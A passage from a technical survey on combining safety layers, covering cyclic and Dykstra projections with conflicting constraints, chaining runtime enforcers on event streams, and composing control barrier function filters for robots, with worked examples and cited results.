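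The approaches differ in what a layer must reveal. A single solver needs the formula of every constraint, while projection methods only send each layer a point and receive the nearest acceptable one. Two suppliers could therefore combine their layers without disclosing their rules. Censor and Zaknoon list another advantage of projection methods, which is that nobody has to transform the original constraints. A small coordinating program can do the adding and subtracting for Dykstra's algorithm. However, each layer must answer many queries per decision, including queries about points that no other layer produced. It must also return the nearest acceptable point, because the theory no longer applies if it returns just any acceptable point.

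On cost, Vestini and Kempf observe that many solvers introduce extra variables and multiply by large matrices, whereas Dykstra's algorithm only adds vectors. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, measured the difference while training simulated agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Each agent has several tasks in order of priority, such as staying on the map, avoiding an obstacle and reaching a goal. For each task i, the training program computes a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the agent's parameters most improves that task. It then looks for an update d that satisfies

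gᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every task i,

so that, to a first approximation, no task gets worse. Among these updates it picks the one nearest to the gradient of the lowest-priority task. Each condition is a half-space, so Dykstra's algorithm applies. The table gives average times in milliseconds for Dykstra's algorithm and three general solvers.

| Number of goals | Dykstra | OSQP | SCS | Clarabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
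| 1 | 0.9 | 18.3 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 79.2 |
| 20 | 22 | 87 | 114 | 154 |
| 50 | 686 | 702 | 803 | 994 |
| 100 | 2,983 | 2,908 | 3,910 | 4,163 |

With one goal, Dykstra's algorithm was about 20 times faster than the best solver, but with 100 it was slightly slower. The solvers ran through CVXPY, a general modelling package whose overhead may explain part of the gap on small problems. All four methods found the same update to within one part in a million, with Dykstra's algorithm limited to 500 rounds.

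The projection is exact here and the half-spaces are convex, but the half-spaces are only linear approximations of the tasks. The convergence theorem of Qiu and colleagues therefore limits the step size to 2gᵢ·d / (Lᵢ‖d‖²) for every task, where Lᵢ bounds how sharply task i's score curves. Whenever the projection has changed the update, d lies on the boundary of some half-space, so gᵢ·d is zero for that task and the permitted step is zero. The theorem therefore gives no assurance for any update that the projection changed. In practice, Dykstra's algorithm made training faster but did not ensure safety by itself. In the one-goal task, the full method avoided the obstacle and reached the goal, but the same method without its scheduler, which spreads training evenly over the tasks, failed to avoid the obstacle.

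### Two constraints with no common point

The conditions in LPPG-RL are always compatible, because an update of zero satisfies all of them. Most stacks have no value that is guaranteed to satisfy every layer. If one layer caps a speed at 3 and another requires at least 5, cyclic projection alternates between 3 and 5 forever.

When both regions are convex, a full round leaves a point in place exactly when it is a point of one region nearest to the other, as Cheney and Goldstein showed in 1959, according to Censor and Zaknoon. Battistoni, Daniilidis and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterization of Regularity via Variational Stability of Alternating Projection Sequences* that, in finite dimensions, the process always converges to a nearest pair of points, one in each region, if such a pair exists. The remaining gap between the two layers' outputs is then as small as the regions allow.

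Two regions may have no nearest pair of points. For example, the region y ≤ 0 and the region above the curve y = 1/x, for positive x, get closer as x grows but never touch. Alternating projections between them keep moving along the curve, with x growing without limit. A cap on x would prevent this.

Battistoni and colleagues also study what happens when the regions are slightly wrong, as they would be if a robot estimated them from sensor readings. They let both regions vary from round to round while approaching the true ones. If the set of nearest points is bounded, the process always approaches that set if and only if the pair of regions is "regular". This means that any point almost in one region, and almost in the other once that other region is shifted across the gap, must be close to a nearest point. Convergence with the true regions does not guarantee convergence when the regions vary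 in this way.

Under Dykstra's algorithm, a conflict shows up in the stored corrections. With the cap of 3, the floor of 5 and a proposal of 4, the cap's correction goes 1, 3, 5 and the floor's goes −2, −4, −6, and both grow in size without limit. In the stall described above, the outputs also repeated for several rounds, but one of the corrections was shrinking towards zero. An engineer who logs only the outputs could confuse the two cases.

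### Three or more constraints with no common point

Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967 that cyclic projection onto three or more regions, at least one of them bounded, settles into a cycle with one point for each layer. The cycle can depend on the order of the layers. Suppose layer A requires a speed of at most 0, B requires at least 10, and C requires between 2 and 8. In the order A, B, C, the speeds cycle through 0, 10 and 8, so the stack returns 8. In the order B, A, C, they cycle through 10, 0 and 2, so it returns 2. The results are at opposite ends of C's range even though C runs last in both orders.

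With two regions, the cycle is the best compromise by some measure. Baillon and colleagues proved that no such measure exists for three or more regions in two or more dimensions, meaning that there is no function Φ of the points in the cycle whose minimisers are the cycles for every choice of convex regions.

The proof assumes that Φ exists and derives a contradiction. For three layers, write Φ(u, v, w) for points u, v and w in the first, second and third regions, and let the process visit the third region, then the second, then the first. Let the first region contain only the origin and the second only a point v. The process then always enters the third region from the origin, so w is the point of that region nearest to the origin. This holds for every convex third region, so Φ(0, v, w) can depend only on w's distance from the origin, except possibly at a countable set of distances.

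Now let v be at distance 1 from the origin and widen the second region to the segment from −v to v. Let the third region be the single point rv, for some r greater than 1 that avoids the exceptions. The process goes from the origin to rv, then to v, then back. As Φ has to prefer this cycle to one through −v, and the mirror-image argument applies when the third region is −rv,

Φ(0, v, rv) < Φ(0, −v, rv) = Φ(0, −v, −rv) < Φ(0, v, −rv) = Φ(0, v, rv).

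The two equalities hold because rv and −rv are equally far from the origin. If Φ existed, a number would be smaller than itself, so Φ cannot exist. The cycles might still minimise something for a particular family of regions, but the theorem means that a team cannot defend the output of an arbitrary conflicting stack as the least bad option on some fixed scale.

The layers come closer to a principled compromise if each one moves the point only a fraction ε of the way to its region. In the speed example with ε = 0.1, the order A, B, C settles at about 5.26 and the order B, A, C at about 4.74. As ε shrinks, both approach 5, which minimises the sum of the squared distances to the three regions. De Pierro conjectured in 2001 that the cycles always converge to such a least-squares point when one exists. Mathematicians have confirmed this for two convex regions, for flat regions in finite dimensions,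 and under several other geometric conditions.

*A Counterexample to de Pierro's Conjecture* (Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson, 2018) shows that the conjecture fails in general. The three-dimensional counterexample uses two vertical line segments and a convex body inside a cylinder. The body has infinitely many corners, which alternate between the top and bottom of the cylinder as they approach one vertical line. The least-squares points form a vertical segment. As ε shrinks, the cycle approaches this segment but keeps moving up and down along it, following the alternating corners, so it never converges to a single point. This does little harm, since every point of the segment is an equally good compromise, and a safety constraint is unlikely to have infinitely many corners.

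Running the layers in parallel avoids the problem. Every layer projects the same point, and the average of the results becomes the next point. The order of the layers then doesn't matter, and the process converges to a least-squares point if at least one region is bounded. Starting from 8, the three speed layers return 0, 10 and 8, which average 6. Further rounds approach 5, which still violates A and B.

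### Repeating the correction during training

A designer can also move the repetition from the running system into training. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) train a neural network to copy an expert driver. After each training step that brings the network closer to the expert, they run a block of safety steps that pull each of its actions towards the nearest safe action. The finished network runs without a safety filter.

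The analysis assumes that the safe actions in each state form a convex set and that the projections are exact. It also has to account for shared network parameters, which ordinary projection doesn't involve. Because all the actions depend on these parameters, correcting the action in one state changes the actions in others.

The designer can compute the projected actions once per block and use them as fixed targets, or recompute them before every safety step. With fixed targets, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step only if the network can reproduce the targets exactly. Otherwise the actions can remain outside the safe set, however many steps the block takes. With recomputed targets, each step only has to move the actions partly in the right direction. If it does so consistently, and the blocks grow longer during training, the violations on the training states tend to zero.

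Cao and Borrelli first tested the method on a small control problem with convex safe sets and exact projections. Training for performance alone produced controllers that left the permitted range in 58% of test runs. Interleaved training reduced this to 0 or 1%, depending on the length of the blocks. Adding a penalty for violations to the training objective could produce controllers that came closer to the best permitted plan, but at the penalty weight that came closest, 10% of runs still broke the limits.

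They then trained networks to race a simulated car.

| Training method | Test runs with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert only | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Penalty for violations, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Interleaved, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Interleaved, recomputed targets | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Recomputing the targets helped as the theory predicts, but the theory does not cover this task because the safe set was not convex and the program approximated the projection by trying 57 candidate actions. Only 6 to 7.5% of the states needed a correction, and 88 to 95% of the squared change made by the safety steps fell on states that needed no correction.

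Cao and Borrelli trace the improvement to the training data instead. The partly trained network helps choose which situations enter its training set, and the safety steps steered it towards safer ones. New networks trained by plain copying on data from an interleaved run had a violation in 13 of 360 test runs, compared with 110 of 360 for those trained on data from an ordinary run. The guarantees cover only the training states, and Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter at run time as a fallback. Such a filter removed every violation from the expert's driving, with a lap time of 5.219 seconds.

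## When can filters on a stream of events be chained safely?

The correctors described so far change one output at a time. A running program produces a sequence of events, such as opening a file, sending a message or making a payment. Many rules, like "log in before reading a file", concern the sequence rather than any single event. Runtime enforcement uses a monitor, or enforcer, to edit the sequence so that it satisfies such a rule, which researchers call a property.

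### What an enforcer must guarantee

Write σ for the events received so far, φ for the set of acceptable sequences, and E(σ) for what the enforcer has released. The notation σ ≼ σ′ means that σ is a prefix of σ′, so that σ′ starts with σ. In symbols, the requirements that Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues (2022) set in *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* are:

- Soundness: if E(σ) is not empty, it is in φ.
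- Transparency: E(σ) ≼ σ, and if σ is in φ, then E(σ) = σ.
- Monotonicity: if σ ≼ σ′, then E(σ) ≼ E(σ′).

Soundness and transparency carry over from single outputs to sequences. For sequences, soundness exempts the empty output, so an enforcer may release nothing while it waits. Transparency also rules out adding or reordering events. Monotonicity means the enforcer cannot take back an event it has released.

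The enforcer releases the longest prefix of the input that satisfies its property and holds back the rest. When a new event makes the whole sequence satisfy the property, it releases everything it was holding and the new event.

No other design meets all three requirements. Transparency requires the enforcer to release every acceptable prefix in full when its last event arrives, and monotonicity prevents it from withdrawing that prefix later. The output must therefore include every acceptable prefix. The output is also a prefix itself, and it is acceptable unless it is empty, so it must be the longest acceptable prefix.

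### Even numbers and multiples of three

Suppose one enforcer requires an even number of events and another requires a multiple of three. The table shows how many events each arrangement has released.

| Events received | Even, then three | Three, then even | One enforcer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

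Suppose four events reach an enforcer that releases only an even number of events, followed by one that releases only a multiple of three. The even enforcer releases all four, but the second enforcer releases three and holds back the last, so the final output is not even. In the reverse order, the multiple-of-three enforcer releases three events and the even enforcer releases two of them, which is not a multiple of three. A single enforcer for both properties would release nothing until the sixth event.

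The sixth event repairs the violation in either order, but the program may stop before producing it, and the enforcers cannot take back events they have already released.

Designing the second enforcer with the first property in mind does not help. Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues study predictive enforcers, which release events early when every permitted continuation will make the sequence acceptable. They prove that, in second position, a predictive enforcer that uses the first property to decide which continuations are possible gives the same output as an ordinary enforcer. The first enforcer only passes on sequences that satisfy its property, so one permitted continuation is to stop there. The second enforcer can therefore release events only when the second property already holds, as an ordinary enforcer does. To repair the chain, the second enforcer would have to check both properties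 on whatever it releases.

### Why a safety property should come first

A property is a safety property if every prefix of an acceptable sequence is also acceptable. "At most three actions" is a safety property, but "an even number of events" is not, because a sequence of four events is acceptable while its first three events are not.

Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues prove that a chain is correct whenever the first property is a safety property. If φ₁ is the first property and φ₂ the second, then for every input σ

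E₂(E₁(σ)) = E₁₂(σ),

where E₁₂ is the single enforcer for both properties. The second property can be any regular property, meaning one that a machine with a fixed number of states can check.

The second enforcer only removes events from the end of the sequence. Shortening a sequence cannot break a safety property, so the final output still satisfies φ₁. The chain also removes no more events than necessary. Any prefix of the input that satisfies both properties satisfies φ₁, so it is also a prefix of the first enforcer's output. The second enforcer releases the longest such prefix.

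The order matters if only one of the two filters enforces a safety property. Suppose a program may take at most three actions, and its actions must include a manager's approval. The program produces three other actions and then the approval. If the limit filter comes first, it passes on the three actions and blocks the approval. The approval filter then receives no approval and correctly releases nothing. In the reverse order, the approval filter waits for the approval and then passes on all four actions. The limit filter blocks the approval because it is the fourth action, and the other three go ahead without it.

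Enforcers for two safety properties can be chained in either order, and so can enforcers for two co-safety properties. A co-safety property, such as "the sequence includes an approval", is satisfied once a certain event occurs and stays satisfied however the sequence continues. Its enforcer releases nothing until that event occurs, then releases everything. The second enforcer in such a chain therefore passes on all of what it receives or none of it, so it never cuts an acceptable sequence down to an unacceptable one.

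The theorem extends to longer chains because several safety properties together form another safety property. An engineer can start with any number of safety properties and end with either one regular property of any kind or several co-safety properties.

### Releasing events only when both enforcers agree

The two enforcers can also run in parallel, each on the original input. A coordinator compares their outputs and releases events only when the outputs are identical. After four events, the even enforcer has released four and the other has released three, so the coordinator releases nothing. After six, both have released all six, so the coordinator releases them too.

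This arrangement works for all regular properties. When the two enforcers' outputs are identical and not empty, they satisfy both properties, because each enforcer is sound. The coordinator also releases everything it can. When the last event of the longest prefix that satisfies both properties arrives, that prefix is the whole input so far, so transparency makes both enforcers release all of it. Their outputs match, so the coordinator releases it too.

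A second parallel scheme releases what the two outputs have in common, which is the shorter output. Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues prove that it works for two safety properties or two co-safety properties. It fails in the even-and-three example, where it would release only three events once the fourth arrived.

If the properties conflict, for example because one requires an even number of events and the other an odd number, the coordinator never releases anything. An observer could not tell this from a long wait. Engineers can rule out such conflicts before deployment, because a program can check whether any sequence satisfies both of two regular properties.

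Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues tested the performance of separate enforcers against a single monolithic monitor for all the properties, and found advantages and drawbacks to using separate enforcers. Separate enforcers can need far fewer states. An enforcer for "a multiple of k events" needs k states, so five enforcers for multiples of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 need 28 states in total. A monolithic monitor needs 2,310, one for each remainder it has to distinguish. However, the monolithic monitor makes one state change per event instead of five and stores held events only once.

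### When layers drop or insert events

The safety theorem assumes that the second enforcer removes events only from the end of the stream. Many monitors instead delete a single event and let the program continue, which can break a safety property.

Suppose one monitor allows a program to send a file only after encrypting it, and a second monitor blocks encryption because it uses too much processing time. The program tries to encrypt a file and then send it. The first monitor allows and records the encryption, but the second blocks it. When the program tries to send the file, the first monitor finds the encryption in its records and allows the action, so the file goes out unencrypted. In the reverse order, the encryption never reaches the monitor that requires it, so that monitor blocks the file. The order matters even though each monitor only allows or blocks single actions, because the monitor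 that requires encryption bases its decisions on earlier events as well as the current one.

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors*, designed a programming language in which a compiler could detect such overlaps before the program runs. Each policy, their word for a monitor together with its rule, has two sets of actions. R contains the actions that the policy regulates, and F contains those that it may suppress or insert. Two policies may run in parallel only if

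R₁ ∩ F₂ = ∅ and R₂ ∩ F₁ = ∅,

so neither may suppress or insert an action that the other regulates. The encryption example fails this test, because encryption is in both R₁ and F₂.

The paper's own example combines a file policy with a logging policy. The file policy closes any files that the program leaves open. A logger running alongside it receives only the program's own actions, so these closings never appear in the log. The language therefore also lets programmers run policies in sequence, where the second receives the output of the first. If the logger runs second, the log includes the closings. Programmers can sequence any two policies this way, but they have to choose the right order themselves.

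Halting the program does not count as an effect in this system, so policies that can only halt have an empty F and always pass the test. This fits the safety theorem, since halting only shortens the sequence. The test also rejects some harmless pairs, such as two policies that suppress the same forbidden action.

### Asking for suggestions before acting

In the encryption example, the first monitor recorded an action that never took place. *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) offers a remedy in Polymer, a system for monitoring Java programs. Before each security-relevant action, Polymer queries the policies for suggestions, and a policy must not change anything while producing one. A component called a combinator merges the suggestions into one decision. A policy updates its records only when the system follows its suggestion.

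With Polymer, the encryption policy would suggest allowing the encryption and the processing policy would suggest refusing it. The refusal would take precedence, so the encryption policy would record nothing and would later block the program from sending the file. The result is the same whichever policy the system checks first.

The standard combinator applies the most severe suggestion. From mildest to most severe, a policy can declare the action irrelevant, allow it, replace its result with another value, refuse it with an error, or halt the program. If two policies propose different replacement values, the combinator refuses the action because neither value has priority.

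A policy can also have the system run other code first and then check the original action again. If both policies do so, the first policy's code runs first. This makes the order of the policies matter again, because the inserted code can change the second policy's suggestion from allowing the action to halting the program. The system also checks inserted actions against the policies, so a policy that responds to an action by inserting the same action could trigger itself forever. Programmers can prevent such loops with a filter that hides selected actions from a policy.

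The most severe suggestion should not prevail when policies grant alternative permissions. If one policy allows only web connections and another allows only connections to mail servers, that rule forbids both. Polymer has another combinator that uses the second policy only if the first would replace, refuse or halt. With these two policies, it permits only web and mail connections.

Bauer and colleagues tested Polymer on an e-mail program of about 50,000 lines, without changing its source code. Their combined policy, about 1,800 lines long, logged messages, asked the user to confirm recipients, restricted network connections and prevented the program from creating executable files. Passing control to a policy and back took about 0.62 milliseconds on the hardware of the time, and they rarely noticed any delay. The test shows that a stack of this size is practical, though it covered only one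 application.

### When events cannot wait

An enforcer can hold an event back only if the program can continue without that event's result. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of AI agents that use tools, considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An enforcer with a buffer can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. But if the agent waits for the payment to go through before it confirms, neither event will ever happen.

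A gate that must decide before each irreversible action cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it spoils a sequence that the confirmation would have made acceptable. The paper proves that a gate of this kind can enforce only safety properties if it must never block an acceptable sequence. Filters that enforce safety properties can be chained in either order, as long as the first refusal ends the sequence. An agent that continues after a refusal can run into the encryption problem.

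*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) studies controllers that read inputs and produce outputs in a continuous series of steps and can neither wait nor stop. The enforcer must immediately replace an unacceptable event with an acceptable one, and it may choose any if there are several. The safety theorem does not cover such enforcers.

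A power limit may forbid running a heater and a fan together, while a fire rule requires the fan whenever the heater is on. Both rules are safety properties, and turning the heater off satisfies them. If the controller turns on both devices, the enforcer for the power limit may switch off the fan, and the enforcer for the fire rule may then switch it back on. The final output again has both devices on, which violates the power limit.

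Deadlines cause a similar problem. *Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties* (Shankar and Pinisetty, 2023) shows that enforcers for timed safety properties do not chain correctly in general. Suppose one rule requires a reply within 5 seconds of its request, and a second rule forbids replies before second 10. The program sends a request at second 3 and a reply at second 4. The first enforcer passes both on, and the second holds the reply until second 10, which is 7 seconds after the request. Delaying the request until second 5 as well would satisfy both rules, but the first enforcer passes it on immediately because the request doesn't violate its rule. The paper identifies conditions on timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, that make such chains correct.

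Real enforcers also have limited memory. *Bounded Compositional Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of enforcers that can each store only a fixed number of events, for properties without timing. It finds conditions that allow chaining for certain groups of properties that otherwise can't be chained. When a buffer fills up, the enforcer has to discard events, so its output may no longer be a prefix of its input. *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* (Shankar, Pinisetty and Jéron, 2023) finds that choosing what to discard is much harder when time matters, because the passage of time can itself satisfy or violate a property.

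## Can a robot obey several safety filters that each work alone?

A moving robot's safety filter must return a permitted command at every instant, because the robot cannot delay a command until it knows what will happen next. Many of these filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the robot's state that is non-negative where the state is safe. Each filter limits the robot's next command according to how close the robot is to danger. Two filters together can exclude every possible command, even if the robot is still in a safe position and either filter alone would keep it safe.

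### From a safe set to a limit on the input

Write x for the robot's state, such as its position and speed, u for the control input, and h(x) ≥ 0 for the safety constraint. For a robot approaching a wall, h can be the remaining gap. The filter requires

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and the gain α is a positive constant. If h falls as fast as this allows, it equals h(0)e^(−αt) at time t, which approaches zero but never reaches it. With a gain of 1 per second, a robot 0.3 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 0.3 metres per second, and at 0.1 metres it must slow to 0.1. A larger gain lets the robot approach faster and brake later.

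In the systems that most of this research covers, the input affects the motion linearly, so ḣ = p + q·u. Here p is the rate at which h would change without any input, q measures the input's effect on h, and both depend on the state. The condition becomes

p + q·u + αh ≥ 0,

so the permitted inputs form a half-space. The function h is a CBF if every state has at least one permitted input. Where q is zero, the input has no immediate effect on h, and the condition must hold without its help.

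The filter then looks for the permitted input nearest to u_d, the input that the robot's ordinary controller wants. This is a quadratic program, which minimises ‖u − u_d‖² subject to the condition. With a single barrier it has an explicit solution, which Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, give as

u = u_d + max(0, η) q / ‖q‖², where η = −(p + q·u_d + αh).

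The number η is the amount by which the desired input falls short of the condition. If there is no shortfall, the filter leaves the input unchanged; otherwise, it projects the input onto the half-space. The angle between the normals of two filters' half-spaces therefore determines whether one filter can undo the other's correction.

### A wall ahead and a vehicle behind

Suppose a robot on a straight track can choose its velocity u freely. A wall stands 0.3 metres ahead. A vehicle 0.2 metres behind the robot is driving towards the wall at 1 metre per second. One filter protects the gap ahead and another protects the gap behind, both with a gain of 1.

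The gap ahead shrinks at rate u, so the wall filter requires −u ≥ −0.3, or u ≤ 0.3. The gap behind changes at rate u − 1, so the vehicle filter requires u − 1 ≥ −0.2, or u ≥ 0.8, which rules out every velocity the wall filter allows.

If the controller commands the robot to stand still, the result depends on the order of the filters. If the wall filter runs first, it leaves the command of 0 unchanged, and the vehicle filter then raises it to 0.8, which is too fast for the wall filter. If the vehicle filter runs first, it raises the command to 0.8, and the wall filter then lowers it to 0.3, which is too slow for the vehicle filter. If the filters keep running, the robot hits the wall after about 0.36 seconds in the first order, and the vehicle hits the robot after about 0.27 seconds in the second.

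For any gaps h₁ ahead and h₂ behind, the filters require u ≤ αh₁ and u ≥ 1 − αh₂. Some velocity satisfies both exactly when 1 − αh₂ ≤ αh₁, which gives

α(h₁ + h₂) ≥ 1.

The table shows what happens to a desired velocity of 0 when α is 1.

| Gap ahead | Gap behind | Permitted by both | Wall filter, then vehicle filter | Vehicle filter, then wall filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
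| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | nothing | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to the distance from the vehicle to the wall, which shrinks by 1 metre per second whatever the robot does. The filters are therefore compatible at first but begin to conflict 1/α seconds before the vehicle reaches the wall. Doubling the gain would make both limits equal to 0.6 in the last row, but the filters would conflict again an instant later. Tuning can delay the conflict but cannot prevent it, because a robot that stays on the track will eventually be crushed.

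A tester who tried each filter separately would find nothing wrong, because the robot can always stop when only the wall is present and can always drive away when only the vehicle is.

### One program for all the filters

As with other projections, putting all the conditions in one quadratic program removes the order dependence and finds a command that satisfies them all, if one exists. If the conditions conflict, the program has no solution and the robot needs a fallback, but the controller can detect the problem. In the serial stack, the last filter would have returned 0.8 or 0.3 without indicating a conflict.

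A general solver can be too slow for a small onboard computer. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, studies a shortcut that uses one matrix formula. It finds the conditions that the desired input violates, then makes the smallest change that puts the input exactly on all of their boundaries. This method can fail in two ways.

Correcting the desired input to meet one condition may break another that it already satisfied. In the last row of the table, a velocity of 0 violates only the vehicle's condition, but correcting it to 0.8 violates the wall's condition.

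The correction may also be acceptable but larger than necessary. Take the two-motor constraints from earlier, y ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0, and the proposal (2, 1), which violates both. The shortcut moves it to (0, 0), where both boundaries meet, although the nearest permitted point is (0.5, −0.5). The change it made, written as a combination of the two normals, is

(2, 1) − (0, 0) = −1 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 1).

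The negative weight shows that the shortcut moved the point onto the first boundary, when the point should have gone past that boundary into the permitted region.

Goel proves that, if the normals of the violated conditions are linearly independent, the shortcut gives the joint solution exactly when the corrected input satisfies every condition and no weight is negative. If either check fails, a program can apply the same formula and checks to other small groups of conditions until one group passes both. With two inputs and ten conditions, there are at most 56 groups to try. The method assumes that a joint solution exists, which has to be established separately.

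### A test for compatibility

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, state a general test. Write each condition as cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, where cᵢ and dᵢ depend on the state. The conditions are compatible at that state if and only if, for all weights λᵢ ≥ 0,

Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0 implies Σ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0.

If some u satisfies every condition, multiplying each condition by its weight and adding them gives Σ λᵢcᵢ + (Σ λᵢdᵢ)·u ≥ 0. When the weighted dᵢ sum to zero, this reduces to Σ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0. The converse is a classical result, Farkas' lemma. If no u satisfies every condition, then some choice of weights makes the weighted dᵢ sum to zero and Σ λᵢcᵢ negative.

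In the wall-and-vehicle example, the wall's condition is 0.3 − u ≥ 0 and the vehicle's is −0.8 + u ≥ 0. Adding them with weights of 1 and 1 cancels u and gives −0.5 ≥ 0, which is false, so no u satisfies both conditions. For general gaps h₁ and h₂, the constants are αh₁ and αh₂ − 1, so the conditions are compatible exactly when α(h₁ + h₂) ≥ 1, as before.

Cohen and colleagues use the test to show that fixed upper and lower limits on suitable outputs are always compatible. An output is a quantity that the engineer wants to keep in range, such as a drone's height. In the simplest case it changes at rate a + b·u, and the conditions for its lower and upper limits are

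a + b·u + α(y − y_min) ≥ 0 and −a − b·u + α(y_max − y) ≥ 0.

With equal weights, a and the input cancel, leaving α(y_max − y_min), which is positive because the upper limit is above the lower one. The wall and the vehicle also set an upper and a lower limit on the robot's position, but the lower limit moves. Its speed contributes the −1 that makes a conflict possible.

"Suitable" means that the inputs can steer each output independently of the others. The vectors b for different outputs are then linearly independent, so the terms in u can cancel only if the two limits on each output have equal weights. With equal weights, the sum is again non-negative.

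A drone's thrust directly affects its vertical acceleration rather than its vertical speed, so limiting its height requires a barrier built in two stages. The designer defines ψ = ḣ + α₁h, whose rate of change does depend on thrust, and treats ψ as a second barrier. The same cancellation then occurs. But thrust no longer affects height if the drone tips onto its side, so Cohen and colleagues had to limit the tilt as well. Limiting height and tilt used up both inputs in their two-dimensional model. To limit horizontal position and height together, they designed the filter for a simpler model with acceleration as the input, and used a second controller to make the drone follow the result. The guarantee then depends on how closely the drone follows it.

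### When the motor is too weak

The result for fixed limits assumes that the inputs have no limits of their own. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how a limit on the input can defeat even one barrier. Their example is a body that moves along a line, with its acceleration u as the input, and one of its constraints is

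position + velocity + 1 ≥ 0.

At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the left side is 0.2, so the body is safe. The left side changes at rate −2.8 + u. With a gain of 1, the filter requires this rate to be at least −0.2, so u must be at least 2.6, but the motor can provide only 2.

An input limit is another condition, so the compatibility test covers it. Here the limit is 2 − u ≥ 0 and the barrier's condition is −2.6 + u ≥ 0. Adding them with equal weights cancels u and leaves −0.6, which is negative, so no input satisfies both. A filter that passed every test on a machine with a strong motor can therefore fail when the motor is weaker.

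*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) takes one input per barrier, each satisfying that barrier's condition, and uses orthogonal projections to combine them into a single input that satisfies every condition. The combined input stays within the input limits if the input set meets a geometric condition.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose a machine has two inputs and three filters, which require

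u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ −1.

Any two of the filters are compatible. The input (0, 0) satisfies the first and second, (0, −1) the first and third, and (−1, 0) the second and third. No input satisfies all three, because two non-negative numbers cannot add up to −1. The compatibility test detects the conflict with weights of 1, 1 and 1, since the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) cancel and the constants sum to −1.

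By Helly's theorem, a finite collection of convex regions in m-dimensional space has a common point if every group of m + 1 regions has one. An engineer must therefore check pairs of conditions for one input, groups of three for two inputs, and groups of eight for the seven joint motors of a typical robot arm. If the inputs have limits, each group's common point must lie within them.

For half-spaces, the number m + 1 comes from the compatibility test. Weights that show a conflict must satisfy m + 1 equations. The first m set each coordinate of Σ λᵢdᵢ to zero, and the last sets the weighted sum of the constants to a negative number, say −1. If these equations have a solution in non-negative weights, they have one with at most m + 1 positive weights. The conditions with those positive weights conflict by themselves.

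The theorem applies only to convex regions, so it does not cover the earlier whole-number example, where each pair of constraints on a number could be met, but all three could not be met together.

Checking every group soon becomes laborious, since twenty barriers on a seven-joint arm form 125,970 groups of eight. A single optimisation over all the barriers would show much faster whether the robot can satisfy them all in a given state. Helly's theorem is more useful for diagnosis. If the optimisation finds no solution, some group of at most m + 1 conditions can't be satisfied together, and the engineer can look for the cause there.

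Checking conditions in pairs can be enough for more than one input if the conditions matter in different places. *Safe and Dynamically-Feasible Motion Planning using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2024) considers a robot with one barrier per obstacle and a progress condition that makes it approach its next waypoint. Under some further assumptions, if each obstacle has a neighbourhood that contains no part of any other, it is enough to check the progress condition against one obstacle at a time. The designer can then choose gains that make all the conditions compatible. This would not help in the wall-and-vehicle example, where both dangers are close at once.

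### Combining the constraints into one barrier

Since a single CBF always permits some input, designers may hope to avoid conflicts by merging several constraints into one function. The smallest of h₁, …, h_N is non-negative exactly when all of them are. But it has a kink wherever two of them are equal, and the filter's output can jump there. Molnar and Ames smooth the kink with

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_N)).

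The combined function is never larger than the minimum of the N constraint functions and at most (ln N)/κ below it, so every state it classifies as safe satisfies all the constraints. A larger κ makes the function follow the minimum more closely but bend more sharply.

Merging does not remove the conflict between the wall and the vehicle. With κ = 10, the combined value is about 0.17. Its rate of change is an average of the two gaps' rates, weighted 0.73 for the smaller gap behind and 0.27 for the gap ahead. The single condition is then u ≥ 1.22. A solver would return 1.22 without reporting a problem, although that velocity is four times what the wall filter allows.

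The robot would then rush away from the vehicle until the two gaps were nearly equal. As the gaps approach equality, the velocity's effects on them nearly cancel, so the required velocity grows without limit. When the gaps are exactly equal, the velocity has no effect on the combined value, and no input satisfies the condition if the gaps add up to less than 1.14 metres. The combined barrier therefore fails slightly earlier than the separate ones, which were compatible down to 1 metre. Their theorem on combining constraints that must all hold bounds the approximation error but does not guarantee that the result is a CBF.

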